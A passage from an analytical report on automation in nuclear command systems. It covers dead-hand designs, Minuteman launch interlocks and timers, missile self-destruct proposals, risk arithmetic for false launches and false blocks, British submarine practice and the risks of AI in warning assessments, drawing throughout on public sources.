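People may also turn to automation because they fear losing control of their weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned each team a cyber weapon that could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, a similar weakness in its own system, both, or neither.

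In the first scenario, 33% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert and none used them. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Of the 97 teams that played it, 81% went on alert and 9% used nuclear weapons. Every team that used them had the cyber weapon. The rate was 21% among teams with only the weapon and 11% among teams that also had the weakness. Many players on teams with only the weakness said it had made them more cautious.

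When arranging their forces, however, many teams responded to the weakness by giving launch authority to lower commanders or automating the launch, so that they could still retaliate. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" and hoped that this would deter the neighbour from attacking first. Another authorised lower commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and intended to tell the neighbour so.

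That last plan has a much looser trigger than Perimeter's, because a failure of the command system could satisfy it without any explosion. Commanders who lost contact would have to work out whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault, possibly with no one to ask.

The game presented an extreme case, in which players learned that the enemy could probably block all their nuclear launches and that there was no clear remedy. Schneider and colleagues say such a weakness is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised command system with few backups. Only 16% of players reported nuclear expertise. Their choices are still informative, because nobody had asked the teams to consider a dead hand specifically, and some came up with one within a three-hour game.

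### Submarines and delegation to people

Critics of automated retaliation reply that countries have safer ways to survive a first strike. Depp and Scharre recommend strengthening the forces that would retaliate. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an enemy cannot expect to find and destroy all of them at once. A country with submarines at sea does not have to respond within minutes, so it has little need for automated launch on warning.

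Submarines protect the weapons but not the person who gives the order. To guard against losing that person, the United States has relied on people and backup communications. From 1961 to 1990 it kept an airborne command post, code-named Looking Glass, continuously in flight with a general on board. If the president dies, the vice-president and others succeed in a fixed order, and submarines can wait until a successor takes over. This works less well for states with few submarines or poor communications with them. Such states are also the most likely to fear decapitation.

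Governments can also authorise people in advance to use nuclear weapons, which is called predelegation. Declassified records show that President Eisenhower gave American commanders this authority for air defence in 1956, and later for some other emergencies. Schwartz and Horowitz write that US presidents up to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. In Britain, each prime minister writes letters for the commanders of the missile submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. The trigger is similar to Perimeter's, but a commander reads the instructions and has time to seek other evidence.

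A person with delegated authority can notice that something does not make sense, as Petrov did. But predelegation also lets more people start a nuclear war, and one of them might do so without good reason. Perimeter shares this weakness because its bunker crew holds a form of delegated authority, but its machinery determines when that authority takes effect.

Submarines and delegation only partly address the argument about commitment, because a rival may believe that the weapons and commanders will survive yet doubt that anyone would order a suicidal retaliation. The surveys are some evidence that automation would reduce that doubt, at least among the public.

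### How small risks accumulate

An automated system has to avoid mistakes for as long as it is in service. If its chance of a false trigger is r in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in n years is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At one false trigger per 1,000 years of operation, 50 years carry a risk of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%.

| Average rate of false triggers | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
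|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 39.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.5% |

If two rivals each operated a system with a false launch rate of one in 1,000 years, the risk of at least one false launch over 50 years would be 9.5%. The two systems would not be independent, because a false launch by one side would cause real explosions on the other side's territory.

Perimeter's record provides little evidence about rates this low. Even if the system had been active for all of its roughly 40 years in service and had never triggered falsely, the 3/N bound used for weapon tests would show only that its false-trigger rate was probably below one in 13 years.

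For Perimeter, a false trigger would give a crew the authority to launch, but they might refuse. If they launched after half of all false triggers, a 4.9% risk would fall to about 2.5%. Leaders can also reduce the risk by keeping the system off in peacetime. At the same rate of false triggers, a system active for two weeks a year would carry a risk of about 0.2% over 50 years. But the rate would probably be higher, since leaders would switch the system on in a crisis or a war, when damaged sensors, broken links and real explosions are all more likely.

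## Which designs fall close to the line?

Most automation in nuclear forces is easy to classify. A stronglink can only keep energy away from the detonators, and a computer that launched missiles whenever a warning display lit up would be initiating automation. Designs that block a launch at one moment and assist it at the next are harder to classify, as are those that act only after a human has given the order.

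Three tests can help to sort them. They are this report's own synthesis, not an official standard.

- Silence: if every human falls silent, does the system end nearer to use or further from it?
- Supply: can the machine alone supply any condition that launch requires?
- Stop: can one human action stop it at every stage before the irreversible one?

The result of the silence test can depend on when the silence begins, so the test needs repeating at each stage. The supply test covers conditions that launch would need even without the interlock, such as a commander's order or a second crew's agreement, so it leaves out the interlock's own permission.

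Locking a missile in its silo is a clear case of blocking. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) describes a switch in each Minuteman silo that opens a circuit so a launch command cannot ignite the missile's first stage. The launch crew can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it until people travel to the silo and turn the switch back. If everyone stopped communicating, the missile would stay in its silo, and no machine could turn the switch back in a person's place.

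### Launch unless someone objects

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres. When the two officers in a centre turn their keys, they send the missiles a "vote". Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that a launch takes votes from two separate crews. According to the National Park Service's description of a former Minuteman launch centre, the second vote could come from an airborne command centre instead.

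The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) provide for the timer that holds back a lone launch command while other centres can inhibit it. They set the minimum delay at 30 minutes for some missile systems and six hours for another. The rules suggest that a lone command could take effect if no other centre inhibits it in time, although an officer who manages the launch codes told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves".

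The 1996 rules do not state what happens when the timer runs out, but a delay would have little purpose if a lone vote could never take effect. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, wrote in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* (2010) that the missiles would wait about 30 minutes for crews to cancel an illicit command, then accept it if none did.

Official sources therefore establish the two votes, the power to inhibit and the delay. The claim that a lone vote eventually succeeds rests on Blair's account and an inference from the rules. That claim is consistent with the officer's statement if he was describing a normal launch. The probable purpose of such a design is to let one crew carry out a valid order if an attack destroys every other launch centre.

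Let U be an unlock code that comes with the launch order, V₁ and V₂ the votes of two centres, T the end of the delay and I an inhibit command. If Blair is right, a launch requires:

U AND V₁ AND (V₂ OR (T AND NOT I))

The timer cannot launch anything unless a crew has voted. But after one crew votes, the end of the delay replaces a second crew's agreement, so the design fails the supply test at that link. It also fails the silence test, but only after that first vote, when silence would lead to a launch.

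The design passes the stop test when only one centre votes to launch, since another centre can inhibit the launch. It fails when two or more vote, since, according to Wiese, several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. This protects a valid order against a crew that wrongly refuses it, but it also denies any single crew a veto.

A system that treats silence as consent once the time for objections runs out depends on working communication links, because a fault can also cause silence. In October 2010, launch centres in Wyoming had trouble communicating with a squadron's missiles for about 45 minutes. Blair argued in Time that for most of an hour the crews could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorised launch. An Air Force spokesman disagreed, saying that crews had several safety and control systems throughout and that there was never any danger of an unauthorised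 launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The 1996 rules also allowed a second crew to take the place of the second centre. If only one centre could control a missile, that centre's launch panel normally had to contain only the inhibit code, so the crew there could stop a launch but not start one. At higher levels of readiness, the U.S. Air Force allowed launch codes into that centre, but two full crews then had to be on duty there, and both had to authenticate the order.

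Another remedy would be to make the delay after a lone vote infinite. Before a simulated launch test, staff had to command an "infinite time delay" at every missile in the squadron that was not part of the test. If a lone vote always triggered such a delay, the second vote would have to come from people, and the design would pass the silence and supply tests. However, a sole surviving centre could not carry out a valid order without help.

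### Locks that open by themselves

A lock can also fall on either side of the line, depending on what opens it. According to Blair (2015), Minuteman crews once had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. He says that the code was eight zeros and that crews knew it, although the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. In 1977 Strategic Air Command installed new panels that required crews to enter a code that arrived with the launch order. Without that code, turning the keys had no effect on the missiles.

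The new lock is an interlock because someone outside the launch centre has to send the code. Suppose a computer held the code instead and released it whenever the centre lost contact with its commanders. The panel and the missile would be the same, the lock would still block launches in peacetime, and the crew would still have to turn their keys. But the computer would now remove the block when contact failed, a step that previously required a superior's order.

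The break-up of the Soviet Union shows why the default matters. The Soviet General Staff held the codes that unlocked strategic missiles. Blair (1992) reports in *Break-up of the U.S.S.R* that newly independent Ukraine gained the ability to cut communications at a headquarters through which Moscow's orders normally reached the missiles on Ukrainian soil. This was a crude veto, although Moscow could bypass the headquarters in an emergency. Cutting a link works as a veto only if the weapons need something that comes through it. If the missiles had unlocked themselves after losing contact, cutting the link would have brought them closer to launch.

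Perimeter's transfer of authority to its bunker crew counts as initiating automation at that link, even though the crew still has to decide whether to launch. The transfer lets the crew launch on its own decision, which it could not do before. If the crew also stopped responding, there would be no launch, but the transfer would still have brought the weapons a step closer to use.

The American system may have a milder version of automatic unlocking. Minuteman missiles can accept launch commands from an aircraft as a backup if the underground centres are out of action. The 1996 rules forbade crews to let a "hold-off timer" for the airborne system reach zero without authorisation. They also required staff to lock a missile by hand if access was not authorised and no centre could keep the aircraft out. The U.S. Air Force did not specify what happened at zero, but these rules suggest that the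 aircraft gained access.

If that is correct, silence from the ground would remove a block, and the timer would restore a communication link between the aircraft and the missile. The people on the aircraft would still need a valid order, so the timer would not hand over authority as Perimeter does.

### Carrying out an order

After a ballistic missile leaves its silo, machines steer it, arm the warhead and send the signal to detonate. Frankel notes in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that a modern intercontinental missile's warhead arms only in flight, so no signal can detonate it in the silo.

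These machines fail the silence test badly, because the warhead would still arrive and explode if every human fell silent a minute after launch. They pass the supply test for launch, which people have already ordered, but the result is less clear for detonation, since the fuze supplies the last signal by itself. The stop test depends on treating launch as the irreversible stage, because no one can recall a US missile afterwards.

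Even so, this automation does not initiate nuclear use. It carries out steps toward a detonation that a human has ordered. Problems arise when the order leaves the machine something to judge. A weapon instructed to detonate at a certain height only has to measure its own position, but a system instructed to launch if the enemy attacks has to decide whether there has been an attack, which is most of the decision to go to war. A human gave that standing order, but the resulting launch would not be human-ordered in any meaningful sense.

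A weapon that searches for its target would be somewhere in between. Leaders might, for example, order a strike on mobile launchers and leave software to recognise the launchers. The leaders would have ordered nuclear use, but not the particular explosion.

The time between order and explosion also matters. A cruise missile may fly for hours, and it keeps going even if the president learns that the reason for launching it was false.

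### Stopping a missile in flight

Several people have proposed fitting missiles with a way to stop them after launch. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each would "make every effort" to render harmless or destroy any of its nuclear weapons involved in an accidental or unauthorised incident. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, searched archives and questioned former officials but found no official US study of how to do this for a missile in flight. He and Blair thought the agreement required the two countries to have a way to do it, but the wording could also mean that they only had to use whatever means they already had.

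Frankel proposed a system with four steps:

1. Satellites or sensors at the missile field detect the launch.
2. The people with authority to order a launch decide whether this one was authorised.
3. If it was not, they send a coded signal to the missile through a satellite.
4. The missile or its warhead destroys itself, and the target country receives details that let it check.

The radio equipment would be ordinary. Frankel calculated that a satellite far above the equator would need no more than 12 watts to transmit the signal. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) estimates that controllers could contact an intercontinental missile during its five minutes of powered flight and for most of the next 20 to 25 minutes.

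Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest option, but the target country would still see the warhead coming and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted an explosion that the other side could observe. A conventional explosion might be faked, so he suggested that the warhead could produce a very small nuclear explosion in space, which X-ray detectors would confirm. This is an awkward case for blocking automation because the device would cancel an attack by setting off a nuclear weapon.

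Blair distinguished two designs for self-destruct systems. In an active system, someone has to send a signal to destroy the missile. In a passive system, the missile destroys itself a few seconds after launch unless it has already received a code that allows it to fly. He thought Russia could readily adapt its existing missiles for the passive system. Many already carried sensors and an explosive charge that would destroy a missile if it strayed from its path during an authorised strike.

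| | Active system | Passive system |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone falls silent after launch | The missile flies on | The missile destroys itself unless it already has the code |
| What people must do to stop a wrongful launch | Notice it, decide and send a signal | Nothing, if the missile never received the code |
| Main way to lose a valid launch | A destruct signal sent by mistake or by an enemy | A missing code |

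Neither design can launch a missile, so both are blocking automation. The passive system is more fail-safe, but it would not help a president who validly ordered a launch and then learned that the warning was false, because those missiles would have their code. The active system could help in that case. Allen and Levin cite the 1983 Soviet false alarm and argue that if Moscow had retaliated, its leaders would have learned of their mistake within minutes.

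American commanders have long objected that an enemy might use such a device to destroy missiles launched on a valid order. Allen and Levin quote General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, who feared that people with inside knowledge could "dud" the weapons. The Air Force and the Navy were still making the same argument in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times. Unlike an ordinary faulty part, one compromised system might disable many missiles at once.

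Frankel replied that the signal could be a random number, which an enemy would have to guess. A code of 32 binary digits has 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion. If the missile accepted no more than 100 attempts, the chance of a correct guess would be:

100 / 2³² ≈ 1 in 43 million

This addresses the fear that someone could guess the codes, but not that someone could steal them. To guard against theft, Frankel proposed splitting the codes between several places and adding a separate "disable code", which would permanently switch off the destruct device once leaders had irrevocably decided on war. He admitted that some risk of espionage would remain. Allen and Levin argue that modern cryptography makes a secure link possible and want one on Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman. Their argument also assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, which stronger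 encryption cannot guarantee.

The disable code is a borderline case because it removes an interlock. The system stays on the blocking side of the line as long as a person sends the code. If a computer sent it automatically with every launch order, the device would be useless against an order given in error.

Another objection is that leaders might launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds. Frankel himself pointed out that a destruct system would give them about 20 more minutes after launching to assess an attack, which would make a threat to launch on warning more credible. He doubted that any president would use it to "play chicken", citing presidents' caution over the previous 40 years. But none of those presidents had the device, so their caution is weak evidence of how presidents would behave with one.

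Suppose that the device makes leaders k times as likely to launch on a false warning, and that it fails to stop the missiles with probability d. The risk that wrongly launched missiles arrive falls only if:

k × d < 1

If leaders became five times as likely to launch, the risk would halve with a device that failed one time in ten, but rise by half with one that failed three times in ten. Even a device that always worked could act too late if the other side saw the launch and fired back.

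The idea resurfaced in 2001, when Sam Nunn suggested that the United States, Russia and other countries install self-destruct devices, which he thought would be cheaper and more effective than missile defence against an unauthorised launch (Cole 2001, *Strategic Weapons*). Allen and Levin wrote that the United States still had no such capability as of 2024. An automatic self-destruct device might also conflict with the US pledge to keep a human in the loop, which covers decisions to terminate nuclear use.

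### Advice that leads to an order

A warning system may have no connection to any weapon and still cause a launch. If it falsely shows an attack, the president may validly order retaliation. If it misses a real attack, he may have no reason to give an order. Neither mistake counts as a false launch or a false block.

Such a warning system passes all three tests. If people stop responding, its warnings go unread. It supplies no formal condition for launch, and the president can stop the process by doing nothing. But it fails the supply test if the test is applied to what happens in practice. A president who intends to launch before enemy missiles land will wait for a warning, and may feel unable to refuse once it comes. Blair wrote that having only five or ten minutes to decide leads to a "quick, almost automatic decision".

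Experts have disagreed about the policy of launching on warning: Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government, saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post* (National Security Archive, 2019). The more a country relies on this policy, the more its warning system functions as a launch trigger.

AI makes the boundary harder to see. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, worries less about a machine with launch authority than about AI in the surrounding systems. For example, a model might misread images from a conventional surveillance network. Other software could pass the error on, and analysts could build it into an assessment for the president, who might not know that AI had contributed to it.

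Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". The two statements are consistent only if "directly" has a narrow meaning. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help planners who have days to work, but a president with a few minutes could do little with the information.

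A system falls closer to the line when leaders would not give the order without its output and nothing independent could contradict it. Influence on a president is too broad a test, since it would also cover radar and telephones. If one model merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the president would see only that assessment, and an error in the model could make it wrong even when both sensors were working.

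Advisory systems can also be built mainly to encourage restraint. In 1992 Blair argued that improvements to warning should first reduce false alarms, rather than improve the detection of a massive attack. He supported Garwin's idea that Russia and the United States should place sensors in their missile fields and send the signals to both countries' warning centres, so that each could see that the other's missiles were still in their silos. Even this system would need a rule for handling missing signals, because if a sensor failed during a crisis, the other side might take the silence as evidence of a launch.

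### Where the tests disagree

| Case | If everyone falls silent | Does the machine supply a condition? | Can one action stop it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile locked by hand in its silo | No change | No | Already stopped | Blocking |
| Lone Minuteman vote with a timer | Nearer to use, on Blair's account | Yes, in place of a second vote | Yes | Initiating at one link |
| Lone vote with an endless delay | No change | No | Yes | Blocking |
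| Timer that opens access for an aircraft | Probably nearer | Access, but not an order | Yes, while a centre can deny access | Close to the line |
| Perimeter's transfer of authority | Nearer | Yes, in place of a superior's order | Yes, if headquarters can signal or the crew refuses | Initiating at one link |
| Flight, arming and fuzing | Nearer | Not for launch | Only before launch | Carrying out an order |
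| Active destruct system | Missile flies on | No | Yes | Blocking |
| Passive destruct system | Further from use | No | Yes, by withholding the code | Blocking |
| Warning and advice | No change | Not formally | Yes, by giving no order | Depends on how leaders use it |

The stop test is the most lenient. The lone vote and Perimeter pass it because somebody could in principle intervene, though both fail the other two tests. It can also be too strict, since an ordinary Minuteman launch fails it because several centres can override one that objects, even though people supply every vote. The supply test is therefore the better guide to whether automation is initiating a launch, while the stop test shows how much chance people have to correct a mistake.

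The silence test can mislead after launch, when a missile is moving towards detonation regardless of the added device. A fair test compares the same weapon with and without the automation. In silence, a missile with an active destruct system gets no nearer to its target than it would without one.

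## What does an interlock cost when a launch order is genuine?

An interlock cannot start a launch, but it can block one that a president has validly ordered. Adding interlocks to make a false launch less likely therefore increases the risk of blocking a valid order.

### Adding more interlocks

Suppose that each interlock has a probability p of failing to block a launch that nobody ordered, and a probability q of wrongly blocking one that somebody validly ordered. If a weapon has n interlocks, they fail independently, and all of them must give permission, then:

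P(false launch) = pⁿ

P(false block) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A false launch requires every interlock to fail, but a single wrongful refusal can block a genuine launch. The table uses illustrative values of 0.001 for p and 0.01 for q. The value of q is a guess because the U.S. Air Force publishes limits for accidental arming and launch but none for accidental safing.

| Arrangement | Chance of a false launch | Chance of a false block |
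|---|---|---|
| One interlock | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Two, and both must permit | 1 in a million | 1.99% |
| Three, and all must permit | 1 in a billion | 2.97% |
| Three, and any two can permit | About 3 in a million | 0.03% |

In the last arrangement, each kind of error needs at least two interlocks to go wrong together:

P(false launch) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

P(false block) = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 3q²

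Compared with requiring all three, this arrangement cuts false blocks a hundredfold but makes false launches about 3,000 times as likely. It is the only arrangement in the table that makes both errors less likely than a single interlock does.

Nuclear forces already use similar rules for people. Russian missile forces reportedly need a code from two of three briefcases, and any two of a Minuteman squadron's five launch centres can supply the votes for a launch. An officer quoted by Wiese says the Minuteman system has "no single points of failure anywhere". He presumably means that essential parts have backups, because an interlock that must give permission is a single point of failure for a valid launch unless it has a backup.

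### Failures with a shared cause

The one in a billion depends on the three interlocks failing independently. Suppose instead that 1% of failures have a cause that defeats all three at once, such as a design error or a fire. The chance of a false launch is then:

(0.99p)³ + 0.01p ≈ 1 in a billion + 1 in 100,000

The shared term is about 10,000 times the other one, so the total is effectively one in 100,000. More interlocks of the same kind would not reduce it. Going from two interlocks to three lowers the chance of a false launch only from 11 in a million to 10 in a million, while raising the chance of a false block from about 2% to 3%. Engineers would gain more by making the interlocks different from one another. Shared causes also strengthen the case for letting any two of three interlocks give permission, since the chance of a false launch is then 13 in a million, not much higher than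 the 10 in a million when all three must agree.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more basic objection to this kind of calculation in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019). She argues that combining the reliabilities of separate parts works only if each part behaves in the whole system as it does alone. Complex systems can fail even when every part meets its requirements. On the Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs produced stray signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. Neither the legs nor the software had failed, and testing each separately would not have revealed the problem.

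In her other example, a Navy pilot followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The substitution feature, which would have helped a genuine order succeed, launched a missile that nobody meant to fire.

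Leveson credits the safety record of nuclear weapons largely to simple mechanical devices, and she wants designers to use hardware instead of software where hardware gives more assurance.

### How much worse is a false launch?

A third interlock reduces the chance of a false launch by about one in a million and raises the chance of a false block by about one percentage point. If threats of a false launch and genuine orders were equally common, the third interlock would be worth adding only if a false launch were at least about 9,800 times as bad as a false block. For the second interlock, the threshold is about ten times.

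US nuclear weapons have been in many accidents, while no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This record favours more interlocks, although planners care about the one occasion when a president might give the order.

The size of the force matters too. If 400 missiles each had three interlocks of their own, and each interlock independently blocked about 1 percent of valid launches, an order to launch them all would lose about 12 missiles. The other 388 would still launch, whereas one missile launched by mistake could start a war.

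But if the whole force depends on the same three interlocks, 2.97% is the chance that nothing launches. This suggests putting interlocks in individual weapons where possible, and adding a backup for any interlock that controls the whole force.

### Zeros on the Minuteman panel

Strategic Air Command seems to have worried more about an interlock blocking a genuine launch order than about an unauthorised or accidental launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that Blair, in a 2004 essay, accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of a 1962 directive from President Kennedy. Kennedy had wanted extra authorisation requirements to make an unauthorised or accidental launch less likely. Blair said the Air Force chose eight zeros as the Minuteman code because it was more concerned about obstacles to a timely launch.

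The documents that Blair cited in his 2015 reply to the Air Force's denial support him on the main point. A June 1973 technical manual states that the code switches on the launch panel should "under normal conditions" be at eight zeros, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. Under the March 1978 edition, crews had to insert an unlock code. According to a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, the modification removed the code from the launch centres, which ended their "independent launch capability".

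The Air Force's denial may still be literally true. The 1973 manual mentions a separate "secure code" that the panel supplied when a crew member turned a switch, so the zeros may have been a panel setting and not the code that reached the missile. Either way, the crew did not need a code from anyone outside the launch centre. The motive is less certain, because Blair worked with the panels but did not choose the setting, and the passage he quotes from the command's history explains only why the command later changed them.

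Official policy also allows for concern about false blocks. The Department of Defense's safety manual, *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996), called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements" and for permissive action links that would delay unauthorised use "while facilitating authorized use". It defined "prevent" as making an event as unlikely as possible, without absolute assurance.

### British submarines without coded locks

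In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, recommended permissive action links (coded locks) to the defence secretary, according to *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a BBC report based on archive papers. The Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might "act in defiance of their clear orders". Neither the Navy nor the Royal Air Force fitted the locks.

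For years the government avoided the subject in public. When a peer asked in 1995 whether the new Trident missiles would have coded locks, a minister declined to discuss command arrangements in detail (Hansard, 1995). After the BBC's report, the Ministry of Defence defended its safeguards for political control of the weapons (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007).

John Gower, a rear admiral who had been responsible for nuclear policy at the ministry, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that the submarines have no permissive action links because of the "last resort" policy behind the prime minister's letters to their commanders. If an attack had destroyed the government and its communications, nobody might be left to send a code, and a lock that needed one could permanently block any launch the letter ordered.

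Britain relies on people for the checks that a coded lock might provide. From the moment the prime minister authenticates an order, two operators handle it at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate it. The captain may open the letter only after a long process to establish that a devastating attack has probably taken place. Britain therefore depends more heavily on the crew's loyalty than it would with a code held ashore.

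According to Gower, the communications system has never failed to deliver a test firing message to a submarine in more than 50 years. Calculating a failure rate from that record would require the number of tests, and the tests took place in peacetime. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the full system in the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack.

### Could an enemy trigger the block?

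A random fault in a few missiles should have little effect on deterrence, because an attacker cannot know which missiles will fail. A block that an enemy could trigger would be more serious, since the enemy might use it to disable the whole force just before attacking.

Suppose that an attacker would gain G and suffer harm P from retaliation. Let R be the chance of retaliation if the attacker does not interfere, and b the chance that the attacker manages to block it. Attacking pays only if:

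R × (1 − b) × P < G

If R is 90% and P is 100 times G, the attacker needs to be almost 99% sure of blocking the retaliation. Few leaders could be that confident in a method they could never test against the real system. If P is only twice G, the attacker needs to be only 44% sure. The objection is therefore stronger when an attacker values its goal highly or expects only limited retaliation.

Leaders can also overestimate what they can do. In a wargame run by Schneider and colleagues, only teams with a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that an ability to block the other side's weapons can encourage a first strike, although the cyber weapon affected the whole command system.

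Designers can limit what an enemy could reach. A lock that works only by hand, or one inside a warhead with no outside connection, gives a distant attacker little to interfere with. If submarines, bombers and silos use different interlocks, no single action is likely to stop them all. But a government that can't reach its own interlock from a distance can't use it to stop a launch at the last moment. In 1996 the Department of Defense recognised such trade-offs by requiring officials to consider safety, security, survivability and use control together.

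### Overruling a lawful order

Only the president can authorise a US nuclear strike. Whether a machine that blocks his order overrules him depends on what it checks. An interlock that requires a correct code or a second crew member enforces the government's own requirements for a valid order. Software that evaluated whether the target was justified would substitute its assessment for the president's. Most of the American interlocks described in public documents enforce the government's requirements or check the weapon's condition and surroundings.

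A faulty interlock can still stop a lawful order without anyone deciding to disobey, just as a dead radio or a rocket motor that fails to ignite can. Governments can add an override for such cases, but someone could misuse it to bypass the interlock in peacetime. Requiring two people to agree to an override would reduce that risk.

People can block lawful orders too. In a published response to Gower, Robert Forsyth, a former second in command of a British Polaris missile submarine, recalled agreeing with a fellow officer that they would not fire unless they had positive indications that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and wrote that it had left "a gaping hole" in the security of Britain and NATO.

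Forsyth's defence was that a genuine order may be unlawful. He argued that a commander must judge whether an attack would be disproportionate, not just confirm that the order came from the prime minister. No code can make that judgement. Gower's complaint also has merit, because a government can test how often a machine wrongly blocks an order but cannot measure a secret agreement between two officers.

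Some states may see the crew as the least reliable part of the launch chain. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Russia automated retaliation because it did not trust its people to use the weapons. He is confident that American crews would obey. His explanation only partly fits Perimeter, because the best evidence suggests that the system leaves the final decision to its bunker crew.

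### Pressure to delegate or launch early

A government that fears an interlock could block a genuine order might give commanders launch authority in advance, as some teams in the wargame did, or launch on warning before an attack can cut off its orders. Either response could raise the risk of nuclear war by more than the interlock reduces it.

Launch on warning seems to have had causes other than fear of a coded lock. In an interview for the National Park Service, Blair recalled that Minuteman crews could decode an order and fire within about 60 seconds, and that the command was "poised to launch on warning". He served in the early 1970s, when by his account the crews needed no code from outside. The vulnerability of missiles in fixed silos is a more likely reason for the policy.

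According to the National Security Archive, deeply critical assessments appeared in the early 1980s, amid hints that launching on warning or under attack had become part of Pentagon policy. The policy outlasted the Cold War, and the alert status of the Minuteman force did not change when the war ended.

The pressure an interlock creates depends on what it needs during an attack. A stronglink inside a warhead needs nothing from the capital, so losing the capital does not cause it to block a launch. A coded lock needs a code, but a government can send the code by several routes and let designated successors release it.

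An interlock could also prevent a valid order from being carried out by delaying it. A 30-minute delay could be too long if the missiles must launch before enemy warheads arrive, but it would matter very little for a British submarine normally at several days' notice to fire. States with forces that can survive an attack can therefore accept slower and stricter interlocks.

### Can extra safeguards backfire?

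The political scientist Scott Sagan has a different concern, that extra safeguards may not make weapons safer. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he compared two theories of accidents. High-reliability theorists believe that a professional organisation can almost eliminate serious accidents through training, backups and learning from mistakes. Normal accident theorists, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, expect serious accidents sooner or later in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene. The US nuclear command was a hard test for normal accident theory, because few organisations had stronger reasons to avoid accidents. Sagan concluded that the record of near misses still fitted that theory better.

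One of his cases was the 1968 crash of a B-52 at Thule. The aircraft had been monitoring an early-warning radar so that its crew could report whether the base was intact if commanders lost contact with the radar. If the aircraft had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they might in an attack, and the flight could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

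In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) applied the argument to proposals for more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned of three problems. In a common-mode error, an added part fails in a way that harms the others. For example, if each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, a force of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one disloyal guard. In social shirking, people take less care because they expect a colleague to catch mistakes. In overcompensation, people take more risks because the system seems safer.

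The new Minuteman panels may be an example of overcompensation. According to the history quoted by Blair, Strategic Air Command wanted a lock that would prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept". Blair says the aim was to save money by employing fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and need rest. The command was adding one safeguard so that it could relax another, the two-person rule. Blair also says crews had already been sleeping on duty. If so, the lock was probably an improvement, since the second officer had not always been keeping watch.

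Redundancy can be a concern for a whole arsenal. Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that Pakistan might run into Sagan's problem if it set up a second arsenal outside its normal depots. Such an arsenal might be harder to destroy in an attack, but it would give Pakistan more sites to guard.

Other researchers accepted parts of Sagan's argument. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards, unlike independent machine parts, affect one another's performance. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred an approach based on risk assessment. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not how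 often it occurs in real forces.

The argument applies less directly to mechanical interlocks such as stronglinks, because only the people who design, inspect and operate them might become careless when engineers add another. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, treats firm presidential control as part of an official Cold War story "for public consumption". In his reply to the Air Force, he contrasts its 1962 claim that Minuteman was perfectly safe with a crew manual from that year, which warned that one type of alarm meant about half the conditions for a launch were already in place.

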